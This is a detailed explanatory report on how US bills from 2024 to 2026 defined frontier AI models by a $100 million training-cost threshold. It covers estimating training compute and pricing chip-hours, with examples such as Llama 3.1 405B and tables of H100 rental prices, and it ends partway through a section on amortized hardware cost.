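# Which frontier AI models would meet $100 million training-cost definitions, 2023 to 2026

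## What the $100 million definitions require

Several US bills from 2024 to 2026 used a training-cost threshold, usually $100 million, to decide which artificial intelligence models or developers their safety duties would cover. California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, applied that threshold to individual models. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act), which the legislature passed in June 2025 and later rewrote, applied it to both individual models and a developer's total spending. Bills in Michigan and Illinois used the same figure in other ways.

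SB 1047's cost threshold was meant mainly to reassure smaller firms. Inside Global Tech, a legal blog, describes it as a way to exclude small companies' models. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a staff analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, makes the same point in response to critics who feared the bill would hurt startups.

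None of these definitions ever bound a developer, so calling GPT-4 or Grok a "covered model" is hypothetical. The classification also usually relies on outside estimates, because developers seldom disclose what a model cost to train.

### Training, operations and chip-hours

An AI model of the kind these bills address is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer combines with an input, such as a question, to produce an output. To train the model, the developer runs huge amounts of text, images or other data through it, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts the weights slightly, many times over. The standard measure of a training run's size is the amount of arithmetic it takes, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A single multiplication, for example, is one FLOP. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. Most of the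 bills set their threshold at 10^26 FLOP, a 1 followed by 26 zeros.

The 10^26 threshold is a total number of operations, not a speed, although CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of AI laws, mistakenly defines the unit as operations per second. Speed determines only how long the work takes. SB 1047 also regulated large computing clusters, which it defined partly by a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. Running at exactly that speed, a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about 11.6 days. Real runs are slower because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. At 40 percent utilization (the share of peak speed that a run achieves), the same job would take about 29 days.

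Developers train large models on thousands of specialized chips, which they own or rent from cloud companies. A chip-hour is one chip used for one hour, and an H100-hour is one hour on Nvidia's H100, a common training chip. Ten thousand chips running for 100 days use 24 million chip-hours. The cloud rental cost of that run is $72 million at $3 per chip-hour and $120 million at $5. The break-even price, at which the run costs $100 million, is about $4.17.

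A developer also uses computing power for small experiments and failed runs before the final training run, which produces the released model. Training often continues after the main run, through fine-tuning (further training on additional data) and reinforcement learning, in which the developer scores the model's answers and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The bills differ in how much of this work they include.

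### California's SB 1047

The wording of the passed bill survives in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an unofficial copy in a public archive of AI legislation. Before 2027, a newly trained model was a covered model if it met two conditions together:

- The compute condition: training used more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations.
- The cost condition: that computing cost more than $100 million, valued at average cloud market prices on the date training began, "as reasonably assessed by the developer."

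Legislators took the operations figure from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which required reports on models above that threshold.

The cost condition covers only computing, not salaries, data or office space. Developers must value their chip-hours at cloud market prices, even if they train on their own chips, as Google does, or have negotiated a deep discount. They must use the prices on the day training starts, even if prices fall by half before it ends.

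The developer does the calculation and has to do it early. Several of SB 1047's duties, including having a written safety protocol and being able to shut the model down, applied before initial training began, so a developer would have had to forecast both the number of operations and the cost. An outside estimate made after release can suggest what a reasonable assessment would have been, but the bill gave it no legal weight.

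The bill does not specify which chip's price to use, or whether "average" means the hourly list price or the lower rate that a customer gets for a year's commitment. It also does not use the phrase "final training run". "Trained using" most naturally refers to the computing that shaped the released weights, but the text does not expressly exclude a failed attempt.

Fine-tuning an existing covered model also created a new covered model if it used at least 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The version that the Assembly committee analyzed in June 2024 had only the operations threshold for fine-tuning; the cost threshold was added later.

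SB 1047 would also have updated the two conditions differently. From January 1, 2027, California's Government Operations Agency could have replaced both operations figures by regulation, and the original figures would have applied until it did. The agency would have had no such power over the dollar amounts, which would have risen each year from 2026 with California's consumer price index. At 3 percent inflation, one adjustment would have raised the threshold from $100 million to $103 million. The exact SB 1047 threshold for models trained in 2026 is therefore slightly above $100 million, but the difference is far smaller than the uncertainty in any cost estimate.

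### New York's RAISE Act as passed in 2025

The final text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), has the same joint test under another name. A "frontier model" is one trained with more than 10^26 operations whose "compute cost" exceeds $100 million. The definition of compute cost is tighter than California's, covering only computing for the final training run, at average *published* market prices of cloud compute *in the United States*. Counting only the final run lowers the result, while the word "published" suggests list prices rather than private contract prices, which would tend to raise it.

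That restriction applies only to the cost. The operations count has no matching limit, so lawyers could argue over whether reinforcement learning after the main run counts toward the 10^26 operations but not toward the $100 million.

A model could also qualify through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a larger one so that it acquires similar abilities. A model distilled from a frontier model qualified if its own compute cost exceeded $5 million, even if it used fewer than 10^26 operations.

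Most of the act's duties fell on a "large developer." The "B" print of the bill, which passed, defines this as a developer that has trained at least one frontier model and has spent over $100 million in total compute costs on training frontier models. Some summaries also require more than $5 million in spending on one model, but that requirement was in the New York State Senate's earlier "A" print and is not in the B print's definition. The B print instead applies the $5 million figure to the distillation route, for which the A print set no minimum cost. The A print also counted the cost of computing used "in training a model," without limiting it to the final run.

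The aggregate test in the passed version adds little, because a developer that has trained one model under the main definition has already spent more than $100 million on a frontier model and is therefore a large developer. The test matters for a company whose only frontier models are distilled ones. If each cost $30 million, the company would become a large developer with its fourth. The act set no time limit, so spending from earlier years continued to count toward the total. It exempted accredited universities doing academic research, and it applied only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York.

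### Bills with a dollar test and no operations threshold

Two 2025 bills dropped the 10^26 condition. The simpler one, the original version of Illinois House Bill 3506 (the *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act*), applied to anyone who had trained at least one foundation model (roughly, a general-purpose model trained on broad data) with computing that cost at least $100 million at prevailing cloud prices. It did not specify a date for those prices.

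A committee then replaced that test. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to House Bill 3506* (2025), a large developer must have developed one foundation model with computing worth at least $5 million and, within the preceding 12 months, one or more foundation models with computing worth at least $100 million in total. Some summaries wrongly attribute this two-part test to the final RAISE Act. The Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4668* (2025) has nearly the same structure.

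The two bills differ on which date's prices apply. Michigan values all computing at the market price when the developer used it. The amended Illinois bill uses the same rule for the $100 million total, but values the $5 million model at prices from the start of training. The choice of date can determine whether a run passes $100 million. If rents were $4.50 per chip-hour when the earlier run of 24 million chip-hours began and averaged $4.00 over its course, the run would cost $108 million under a start-of-training rule and $96 million under Michigan's.

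Both bills also refer to computing with which a company "developed" its models, whereas SB 1047 and the RAISE Act use the word "trained." "Developed" could be read to include experiments and failed runs, but neither bill specifies whether it does.

These tests can cover companies that the joint tests do not, because they add up spending across models. A company that spent $120 million in a year developing four models for $30 million each would be a large developer in Michigan, although none of its models would come near meeting the main definition in SB 1047 or the RAISE Act. Because Michigan's test counts only 12 months of spending, a company that built one $150 million model and then nothing for two years would no longer meet it, but would have remained a large developer under the RAISE Act.

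### Why "and" matters

Under a joint test, a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations is outside the main definition regardless of its cost. No known model had reached that threshold when legislators were debating SB 1047. In July of that year, the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) put the largest training run to date, for Google's Gemini Ultra, at an estimated 5×10^25 operations, half the threshold. The firm concluded that the bill covered no existing model and expected models to pass the threshold within a year. Gemini Ultra would not have been covered even if it had cost $500 million to train, whereas the original Illinois bill would have determined its coverage by cost alone.

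The price of computing determines which condition is harder to meet. Let *p* be the cloud price, in dollars, of 10^18 operations. A run of *C* operations then costs *p* × *C* / 10^18 dollars, so a run of exactly 10^26 operations costs *p* × 100 million dollars. When *p* is 1, a run reaches both thresholds at the same size.

When 10^18 operations cost more than $1, the operations threshold determines which models pass the joint tests. At *p* = $2, a run of 7×10^25 operations costs $140 million. It fails the joint tests but passes a dollar-only test, which covers runs above 5×10^25. When computing is cheaper, the cost threshold determines which models pass. At *p* = $0.50, a run of 1.5×10^26 operations costs $75 million and fails both kinds of test, and only runs above 2×10^26 pass. For a single model, then, dropping the operations threshold widens coverage only when 10^18 operations cost more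 than $1. Below that price, both kinds of test cover the same models, and the number of operations needed to pass rises as computing gets cheaper.

Illinois Senate bill SB 3444 of 2026, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, uses the same two thresholds but requires a model to meet only one. It defines a frontier model as one that either used more than 10^26 operations or had a compute cost above $100 million. Both the $140 million run and the $75 million run in the examples above would qualify. The bill leaves "compute cost" undefined, so it does not rule out counting what the developer actually paid. Developers would have benefited from qualifying, because the bill shielded developers of frontier models from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they had published a safety protocol and a transparency report.

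### Legal status in late 2026

No $100 million training-cost test appears to be in force. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*. New York replaced its spending test in 2026, before the RAISE Act took effect. A "large frontier developer" is now one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, the same threshold as in California's later law, SB 53, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. New York also removed the cost condition for models. Under the amended text from the New York State Senate, a foundation model is a frontier model if its training used more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. An Illinois law signed on July 6, 2026 also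 uses a $500 million revenue threshold for developers, as Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* reports.

The remaining dollar tests are in stalled bills. According to the legislative tracker LegiPlex, Michigan's bill went back to a committee on September 18, 2025, and had seen no further action as of June 2026. In Illinois, the House returned HB 3506 to the Rules Committee on April 11, 2025, and SB 3444 went back to the Senate's Assignments Committee on May 22, 2026, according to the Illinois General Assembly's bill pages, *HB3506* (2025) and *SB3444*.

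The main proposal in Congress is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations. Its "large" tier also requires revenue over $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, both over 36 months. The spending requirement counts money paid or incurred for all kinds of development, including security and evaluation, rather than the market value of a training run. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pressing for a committee vote in September. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by September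 17.

| Definition | Unit judged | Conditions | Price rule | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, new model | Model | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million | Average cloud market price at start of training | Vetoed September 2024 |
| SB 1047, fine-tuned model | Model built on a covered model | At least 3×10^25 operations and more than $10 million | Average cloud market price at start of fine-tuning | Vetoed September 2024 |
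| RAISE Act as passed, frontier model | Model | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million | Average published US cloud price at start of training, final run only | Replaced in 2026 before taking effect |
| RAISE Act as passed, distilled model | Model distilled from a frontier model | More than $5 million | Same as above | Replaced in 2026 before taking effect |
| RAISE Act as passed, large developer | Developer | At least one frontier model and more than $100 million in total on frontier models | Same as above | Replaced in 2026 by a $500 million revenue test |
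| Illinois HB 3506 as introduced | Developer | One foundation model of at least $100 million | Prevailing cloud price, no date given | Replaced by committee amendment, March 2025 |
| Illinois HB 3506 as amended | Developer | One model of at least $5 million and at least $100 million in total within 12 months | Start of training for the $5 million; time of use for the $100 million | In committee since April 2025 |
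| Michigan HB 4668 | Developer | One model of at least $5 million and at least $100 million in total within 12 months | Prevailing US cloud price at time of use | In committee; no action shown from September 2025 to June 2026 |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Model | More than 10^26 operations or more than $100 million | None | Back in committee since May 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, large frontier developer | Developer and affiliates | A model above 10^26 operations, revenue over $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, both over 36 months | Actual spending | Introduced July 2026; a cosponsor sought a committee vote in September |

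## Estimating how much computing a training run used

An analyst needs the run's total operations to apply the compute condition and its chip-hours to apply the cost condition. When a developer publishes neither number, outsiders can estimate them from the hardware, the size of the model and its training data, or the finished model's test scores. Epoch AI, a research institute, describes all three methods in *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of AI models.

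### Chips and hours

The hardware method multiplies four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of training × peak speed per chip × utilization

OpenAI, for example, disclosed that a version of its 2020 image model ImageGPT took roughly 2,500 days of computing time on V100s, an older Nvidia chip, to train. Epoch AI multiplied that time by the chip's peak speed of 125 trillion operations per second and an assumed utilization of 30 percent, and estimated 8.1×10^21 FLOP.

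Analysts usually have to guess the utilization. Epoch AI considers 30 to 50 percent typical of large runs. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, gives a wider range of 20 to 60 percent.

A chip's peak speed depends on numerical precision, or how many bits it uses for each number. According to NVIDIA, an H100 peaks at 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit format BF16 and at 1,979 trillion in the 8-bit format FP8, so assuming the wrong format throws off the estimate by a factor of two. The reported size of a developer's cluster can also mislead, because one run may not use all of it. According to Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the company had a cluster of about 24,000 H100s but used at most 16,384 of them to train its largest Llama 3 model.

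The same formula converts operations into chip-hours. In BF16, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 94 million H100-hours at 30 percent utilization, 70 million at 40 percent and 56 million at 50 percent. In FP8 at 40 percent, it takes about 35 million. Lower precision can therefore halve the cost of a run without changing whether it meets the compute condition. SB 1047 counted integer and floating-point operations alike, with no adjustment for precision, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, a set of measurement guidelines from an industry group, recommends the same.

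### Parameters and training data

The parameter method needs no information about hardware. A model's parameters are essentially its weights, and a token is the unit of text it processes, usually a word or part of a word. For a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token, the standard approximation is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations training takes per parameter for each token. To make a prediction, the computer multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a sum, which is two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. If the developer trains on the same data more than once, the tokens count each time.

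A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters to process each token, so the formula uses the number of active parameters instead of the total. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, includes one such model, Trinity Large, in a list of estimates. Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters, with 13 billion active for each token. For 17 trillion training tokens, the formula gives about 1.3×10^24 FLOP. Using the total number of parameters would give 4.1×10^25 FLOP, about 31 times as much.

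The formula leaves out some of the computation for attention, the mechanism that relates each token to others in the text. That computation grows with the length of the text, so Erben and colleagues recommend a more detailed count for models trained mainly on very long documents. The formula also overestimates computation when a developer freezes part of a model, because frozen parameters need about four operations per token instead of six.

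### A check on Llama 3.1 405B

Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B for both methods. It is a dense model with 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405×10^9) × (15.6×10^12) ≈ 3.8×10^25 FLOP

Meta reports the same figure. The hardware method starts from the 30.84 million H100-hours that Meta lists in its description of the model. At full speed in BF16, the chips would have performed about 1.1×10^26 operations in that time. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives a utilization of 38 to 43 percent, depending on the stage of training. This brings the estimate to between 4.2×10^25 and 4.7×10^25 FLOP, which is 10 to 25 percent above the result of the parameter method.

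Part of the gap comes from the approximation in the parameter formula. A more detailed count by Erben and colleagues, which includes attention, gives 4.06×10^25. The rest is harder to explain because Meta does not break down its chip-hours. The hours may include fine-tuning and time lost to restarts, while the utilization figures probably describe the run when it was working normally.

The gap matters for the cost condition. Starting from 3.8×10^25 FLOP and assuming 41 percent utilization gives 26 million H100-hours, about 16 percent fewer than Meta reported. When a developer publishes its chip-hours, pricing those directly is better.

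Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models and found that the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with considerable variation. An error of that size could change whether a model meets the compute condition only if the model's estimated compute is between about 7×10^25 and 1.4×10^26.

Epoch AI uses the parameter method when it has the necessary information, because that avoids guessing utilization. But Erben and colleagues favor the hardware method for regulation because it is simpler, works for any training technique, and doesn't require developers to reveal a model's design. They also suggest that regulators require both calculations and take the geometric mean, which for Llama 3.1 405B would be roughly 4.1×10^25 FLOP.

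### The decline in disclosure

Few developers of leading models now publish as much as Meta did in 2024. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive models. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without training code and made the code open source for four. In 2020, about as many models had open-source training code as had none released. Reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, but Stanford HAI thinks this understates the real growth because so many figures are missing.

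When a developer doesn't publish a model's parameter count, an analyst can try to infer it. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested how many obscure facts a model could recall, on the theory that storing each fact takes a minimum number of parameters. Li calibrated the test on 93 models of known size, but its 90 percent prediction interval extends about a factor of three in either direction. Analysts more often infer a model's size from its speed and price, a method Li considers uncertain by a factor of two or more.

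Recall is also hard to use in the parameter method because, in mixture-of-experts models, it tracks the total number of parameters better than the active number, which the formula requires. The analyst must guess both the active number and the number of training tokens. If each guess has a 90 percent range of a factor of three either way, and the errors are independent, the 90 percent range for training compute is nearly a factor of five either way.

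### Benchmark scores

When an analyst knows too little about either the hardware or the design, the remaining option is to estimate compute from the model's scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of skills such as mathematics and coding. Epoch AI collects the scores of models whose training compute is known and fits an S-shaped curve relating score to compute for each benchmark. It then uses each curve to find the amount of compute that corresponds to the model's score, and combines the results with what else it knows about the developer's computing resources.

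The result is the amount of computing that a typical model in the comparison group would have needed to reach those scores. The estimate will be too high for a developer with better data or methods. To limit this error, Epoch AI compared the leading models of 2024 only with models about as efficient as the Llama 3 family or more efficient.

Estimates of compute based on benchmark scores can still be far off. According to Stanford HAI, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. An estimate from those benchmarks alone would assign the two models similar amounts of compute. A small amount of additional training can also raise a score sharply. Erben and colleagues cite a small model whose accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 45 to 68 percent after fine-tuning that used about 2 percent as much compute as its original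 training. Scores also level off as they approach 100 percent, where a difference of one or two points can correspond to a large difference in compute.

### How accurate the estimates are

Epoch AI gives each model in its database a confidence grade that corresponds to a 90 percent range. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 in either direction, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of about 30.

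Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* grades a compute estimate "Confident" if the developer reported the figures directly, or if the analyst had to guess only the utilization. If the numerical precision is unknown, the grade can drop to "Likely". "Speculative" estimates may rest on benchmark scores, leaks or vague statements by the developer, such as that training took "months". Epoch AI gives GPT-4 as an example, for which it relied on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of the run.

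The table applies the grades to models near the threshold of 10^26 operations. The percentages are based on the simplifying assumption that errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

| Grade | 90 percent range around an estimate of 10^26 | Chance of exceeding 10^26 if the estimate is 2×10^26 | Chance of exceeding 10^26 if the estimate is 5×10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3.3×10^25 to 3×10^26 | 85% | 99% |
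| Likely | 10^25 to 10^27 | 69% | 87% |
| Speculative | 3.3×10^24 to 3×10^27 | 63% | 78% |

A "Speculative" estimate of twice the 10^26 threshold is only modest evidence that a model exceeds it. The estimate would have to exceed 3×10^27 for its whole 90 percent range to lie above the threshold.

The grades are coarse. Each one reflects the least certain of three figures (training compute, parameters and dataset size), so the compute estimate can be more accurate than the grade suggests. For example, applying the "Confident" range to Llama 3.1 405B gives an upper end of 1.1×10^26, just over the threshold, although Meta's published figures leave little doubt that the run was far smaller.

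### What to count as training

Even a developer with perfect records has to decide which computation to count. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), which has the same title as the European study, recommends focusing on pretraining, the large initial run on text and other data. Pretraining compute predicts a model's abilities well, according to the paper, and developers would otherwise have to measure again after every round of fine-tuning.

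Leaving out later training made little difference for Llama 3.1 405B. Erben and colleagues estimate that its supervised fine-tuning used only about 1 percent as much computing as its pretraining. Later training matters more for models that learn to reason through reinforcement learning. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025, the same researchers estimate that post-training used about 20 percent of the total computing.

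Erben and colleagues would count all computing that directly updates the final model's weights, along with any that produces training data specific to that model. The second part matters for reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own training data. AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4×10^13 operations to choose each move and about 10^11 to learn from it, so counting only the learning step would miss more than 99 percent of the computing.

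Synthetic data, training material produced by an AI model, is harder to classify. Erben and colleagues would leave it out if other developers could reuse it, just as they would leave out the effort of people who write ordinary text. But they acknowledge that the European Union's AI Act lists generating synthetic data among the activities that count.

The Frontier Model Forum and Erben and colleagues both exclude discarded versions of a model. Experiments often inform many later models, so assigning them to one would be arbitrary. The Frontier Model Forum also excludes recomputation, in which chips repeat a calculation to save memory, and accepts approximations that change the total by less than 5 percent. The objection to such exclusions is that a developer could strategically leave much of its development work out of the count.

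The choice of which computing to count can decide whether a model passes the threshold. Suppose a developer used 9×10^25 operations for pretraining, and reinforcement learning made up 20 percent of the final training run, as it did for DeepSeek-R1. The developer also used 10^25 operations to generate synthetic data and abandoned an earlier pretraining run halfway through.

| Work included | Total operations | Above 10^26? |
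|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 9×10^25 | No |
| Pretraining and reinforcement learning | 1.1×10^26 | Yes |
| The above and synthetic data | 1.2×10^26 | Yes |
| The above and the abandoned run | 1.7×10^26 | Yes |

Adding the developer's other experiments could raise the total much further. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimated that final runs made up 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024. The shares were 22.6 percent for MiniMax and 12.3 percent for Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies. The final run's share of operations is probably higher than its share of spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

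The bills settle only some of these questions. SB 1047, for example, leaves the treatment of abandoned runs unclear.

Reinforcement learning can also add far more to a run's chip-hours than to its operations, because it uses chips less efficiently. Denain and Wu assume 5 to 20 percent utilization for it in the main description of their method, and a lower range in their appendix. If the developer in the example achieved 40 percent utilization in pretraining and 10 percent in reinforcement learning, on the same chips and at the same precision, the two stages would take the same number of chip-hours. Including reinforcement learning would then raise the operations count by 25 percent but double the rental cost.

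## Putting a dollar figure on the computing

Analysts commonly use four methods to convert a training run's chips and chip-hours into a cost. Cloud rental cost is the price the developer would pay to rent the chips for those hours. Acquisition cost is the full purchase price of the hardware. Amortized cost is the share of the hardware's value that the run uses up, plus electricity. Development cost adds experiments, failed runs and research staff. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) applied all four to leading models and found that results for the same model can differ by a factor of 20.

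### Cloud rental cost

cloud rental cost = chip-hours × price per chip-hour

Choosing the price is the hard part. Large cloud companies such as Google and Amazon post an hourly list price for customers who make no commitment. Customers who commit for one to three years pay less, and big customers negotiate further discounts. Smaller companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, often called neoclouds, usually charge less than the large clouds, and online marketplaces can be cheaper still. According to IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026), Google's list price in July 2026 was about $11.06 an hour for one H100 chip, other large clouds charged up to $12.29, and the cheapest marketplaces charged $1.38.

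Cottier and colleagues used the cloud rental price for a three-year commitment by default. They had asked several cloud providers for quotes and learned that prices are negotiable and can be far below the posted ones. They concluded that the three-year price is, on average, the closest to what a developer would pay, even for a shorter rental. They used the price from about two months before training began, at the cloud provider the developer most likely used, such as Microsoft for OpenAI. Their database held only 90 rental prices from 2015 to 2023, so they sometimes used the price of a similar chip or one from a nearby date.

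This approach estimates what developers actually pay. The bills ask for an average market price, which can be quite different.

### H100 rental prices since 2023

The research firm SemiAnalysis tracks H100 rental prices. Its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes a market index that averages prices across clouds and marketplaces, weighted toward the largest clouds. The firm also publishes on-demand prices, for renting without a commitment, and a range for one-year contracts that covers the middle half of the prices in its surveys. Customers on these contracts typically pay 25 percent in advance. SemiAnalysis reserves its three-year prices for paying subscribers, so the one-year range is the nearest public substitute for the price Cottier and colleagues prefer.

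| Period | Market index | On-demand | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | – | – | $2.70–3.40 |
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | – | $2.65–3.30 |
| First quarter of 2024 | $5.78 | – | $2.50–3.10 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $4.77 | $3.90 | $2.20–2.50 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $3.91 | $2.85–3.15 | $1.90–2.10 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $3.34 | $2.50–3.00 | $1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.45–1.95 |
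| January 2026 | $2.82 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | Sold out | $2.00–2.70 |
| April 2026 | – | Sold out | $2.10–2.70 |

H100 contract prices fell by almost half between early 2023 and October 2025. They then rose nearly 40 percent in five months, from a midpoint of $1.70 to $2.35. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) attributes the rise mainly to demand for AI agents, image and video generation, and openly available models. Memory prices also rose sharply, which made new servers more expensive and led some operators to delay or abandon new clusters. Most people in the industry had expected H100 rents to keep falling as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips arrived.

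The market index barely moved during those five months. According to SemiAnalysis, providers set a fixed on-demand price and change it only occasionally, so when demand rises, chips sell out before the price goes up. Posted prices often lag contract prices. In March 2026, a developer would have seen stable posted prices but found almost nothing to rent.

Measures of H100 rental prices still differed in the fall. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that an index of completed neocloud rentals was $2.74 an hour on October 16, while the median advertised price that week was $3.53. H100 rents rose again in the last week of November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

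The same article put the implied rent of the B200, a Blackwell chip, at $9.52 per hour, while SemiAnalysis's B200 index was $3.68 in April. Part of the gap probably comes from differences in method, since H100 rents changed much less over the same months. Newer chips do more work per hour, so multiplying B200-hours by an H100 price, or the reverse, would misstate the cost.

### Which price is the "average"?

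SB 1047's phrase "average market prices of cloud compute" clearly refers to cloud rental cost, but it could mean any of several of these prices. An average weighted by money spent would be close to contract prices, since SemiAnalysis reports that most rentals by value are contracts of at least several months. But buyers and sellers negotiate contract prices privately, and the largest AI developers mostly sign four- or five-year deals for whole clusters, so the prices most relevant to frontier models are among the hardest for outsiders to check.

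Posted prices are easier to verify, and the RAISE Act as passed specifies "published" prices, which suggests using them. The result still depends on how they are weighted. The $3.53 median in October came from 36 listings by 34 providers and gave a small neocloud's listing the same weight as a large cloud's. An average weighted by market share would count the large clouds more heavily, and their list prices can exceed $11.

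The RAISE Act's definition of compute cost is generous to developers, who make the assessment themselves and need only be reasonable. It is less clear, because published prices vary widely, though the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called it "as clear and generous as one could hope" in *RTFB*, his close reading of the act. The wording adds to the confusion. The passed text from the New York State Senate first describes compute cost as "the cost incurred to pay for compute," which sounds like an actual bill, but the rest of the sentence says to calculate the cost from published prices.

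The choice of price measure mattered most when legislators were drafting SB 1047. In the first quarter of 2024, SemiAnalysis's market index was about twice the midpoint of its one-year contract range. By March 2026, the index was only about 20 percent above the midpoint.

### The break-even price of Llama 3.1 405B

Because it is so hard to settle on one price, it helps to start from the break-even price instead:

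break-even price = $100 million ÷ chip-hours

Meta lists 30.84 million H100-hours for Llama 3.1 405B. The larger figure of 39.3 million on the same page also covers two smaller models. At 30.84 million hours, the computing would cost $100 million if the average price were about $3.24 per H100-hour. An analyst can therefore classify the run by knowing only whether the average price was above or below that.

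| Price per H100-hour | Where that price appears | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| $1.50 | Low end of one-year contracts, January 2026 | $46 million |
| $2.00 | Low end of one-year contracts, March 2026 | $62 million |
| $2.50 | Low end of one-year contracts, early 2024 | $77 million |
| $3.00 | Near the high end of one-year contracts, early 2024 | $93 million |
| $3.24 | Break-even price | $100 million |
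| $3.53 | Median advertised price, October 2026 | $109 million |
| $5.50 | Slightly below the market index for early 2024 | $170 million |
| $11.06 | Google's list price, July 2026 | $341 million |

SB 1047 and the RAISE Act use only prices from the start of training. When the start date is unknown, Cottier and colleagues estimate it by counting back from publication by the training time plus 60 days for evaluation and writing. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on at most 16,384 chips, so the run took at least 78 days. The model was released on July 23, 2024, which puts the estimated start in early March.

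At rents from that time, the Llama 3.1 405B training run cost $77 million to $96 million at one-year contract prices and $178 million at the market index of $5.78. Neither SB 1047 nor the RAISE Act would have covered the model at either price, because it used less than half of 10^26 operations. Under a test based only on dollars, like that in the original Illinois bill, the model would have passed the $100 million threshold at the index price but not at the contract prices.

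The cost condition excludes a run that meets the compute condition only if chip rents are below the run's break-even price. On H100s at 40 percent utilization, a run of 10^26 operations in BF16 takes about 70 million chip-hours and breaks even at $1.42 per chip-hour. The middle half of one-year contract prices stayed above that throughout the period in the table of rents, so at those prices a BF16 run that met the compute condition would also have met the cost condition. FP8 halves the chip-hours, which raises the break-even price to $2.85. Every one-year range since the second quarter of 2024 is below that, so at those prices an FP8 run just above 10^26 operations would have met the compute condition but not the cost condition.

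### Acquisition cost

acquisition cost = number of chips × purchase price per chip, including its share of servers and networking

Besides chips, a developer has to buy the servers that house them and the networking that connects the servers. For three older Nvidia chips, Cottier and colleagues found that a complete server cost 1.54 to 1.69 times as much as its chips, and they used an average of 1.64 where they had no server price. Networking makes up about 19 percent of a cluster's total cost, so it adds about 23 percent to the cost of the servers.

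Hashrate Index's *Announcement* gives a median asking price of $40,555 per chip for new H100 servers in 2026. Adding networking brings the cost to about $50,000 per chip. At that price, the 16,384 chips Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B would cost about $820 million. Meta may have paid less, since it bought them in very large quantities and before the 2026 price increases.

Acquisition cost shows how much money a company needs before it can train a model. It is a poor measure of the size of a particular run, because the hardware costs the same whether the run lasts a day or a year. At $50,000 per chip, a cluster of 2,000 H100s costs $100 million, so by this measure even a one-hour test on it would reach a $100 million threshold. xAI's Colossus cluster contained over $7 billion of hardware in June 2025, according to Epoch AI. None of the bills uses acquisition cost to value a training run, but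 news reports often give the price of a cluster, which readers can mistake for the cost of a model.

### Amortized cost

A developer that buys chips still has them when training ends, but they are worth less. Cottier and colleagues count that loss of value as the cost of the hardware. They assume that chips lose value at a rate of 0.14 orders of magnitude per year as newer ones offer more computing per dollar. A chip is then worth about 72 percent (10^-0.14) of its original value after one year and about 52 percent after two.

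The calculation starts with the hardware's value when training begins:

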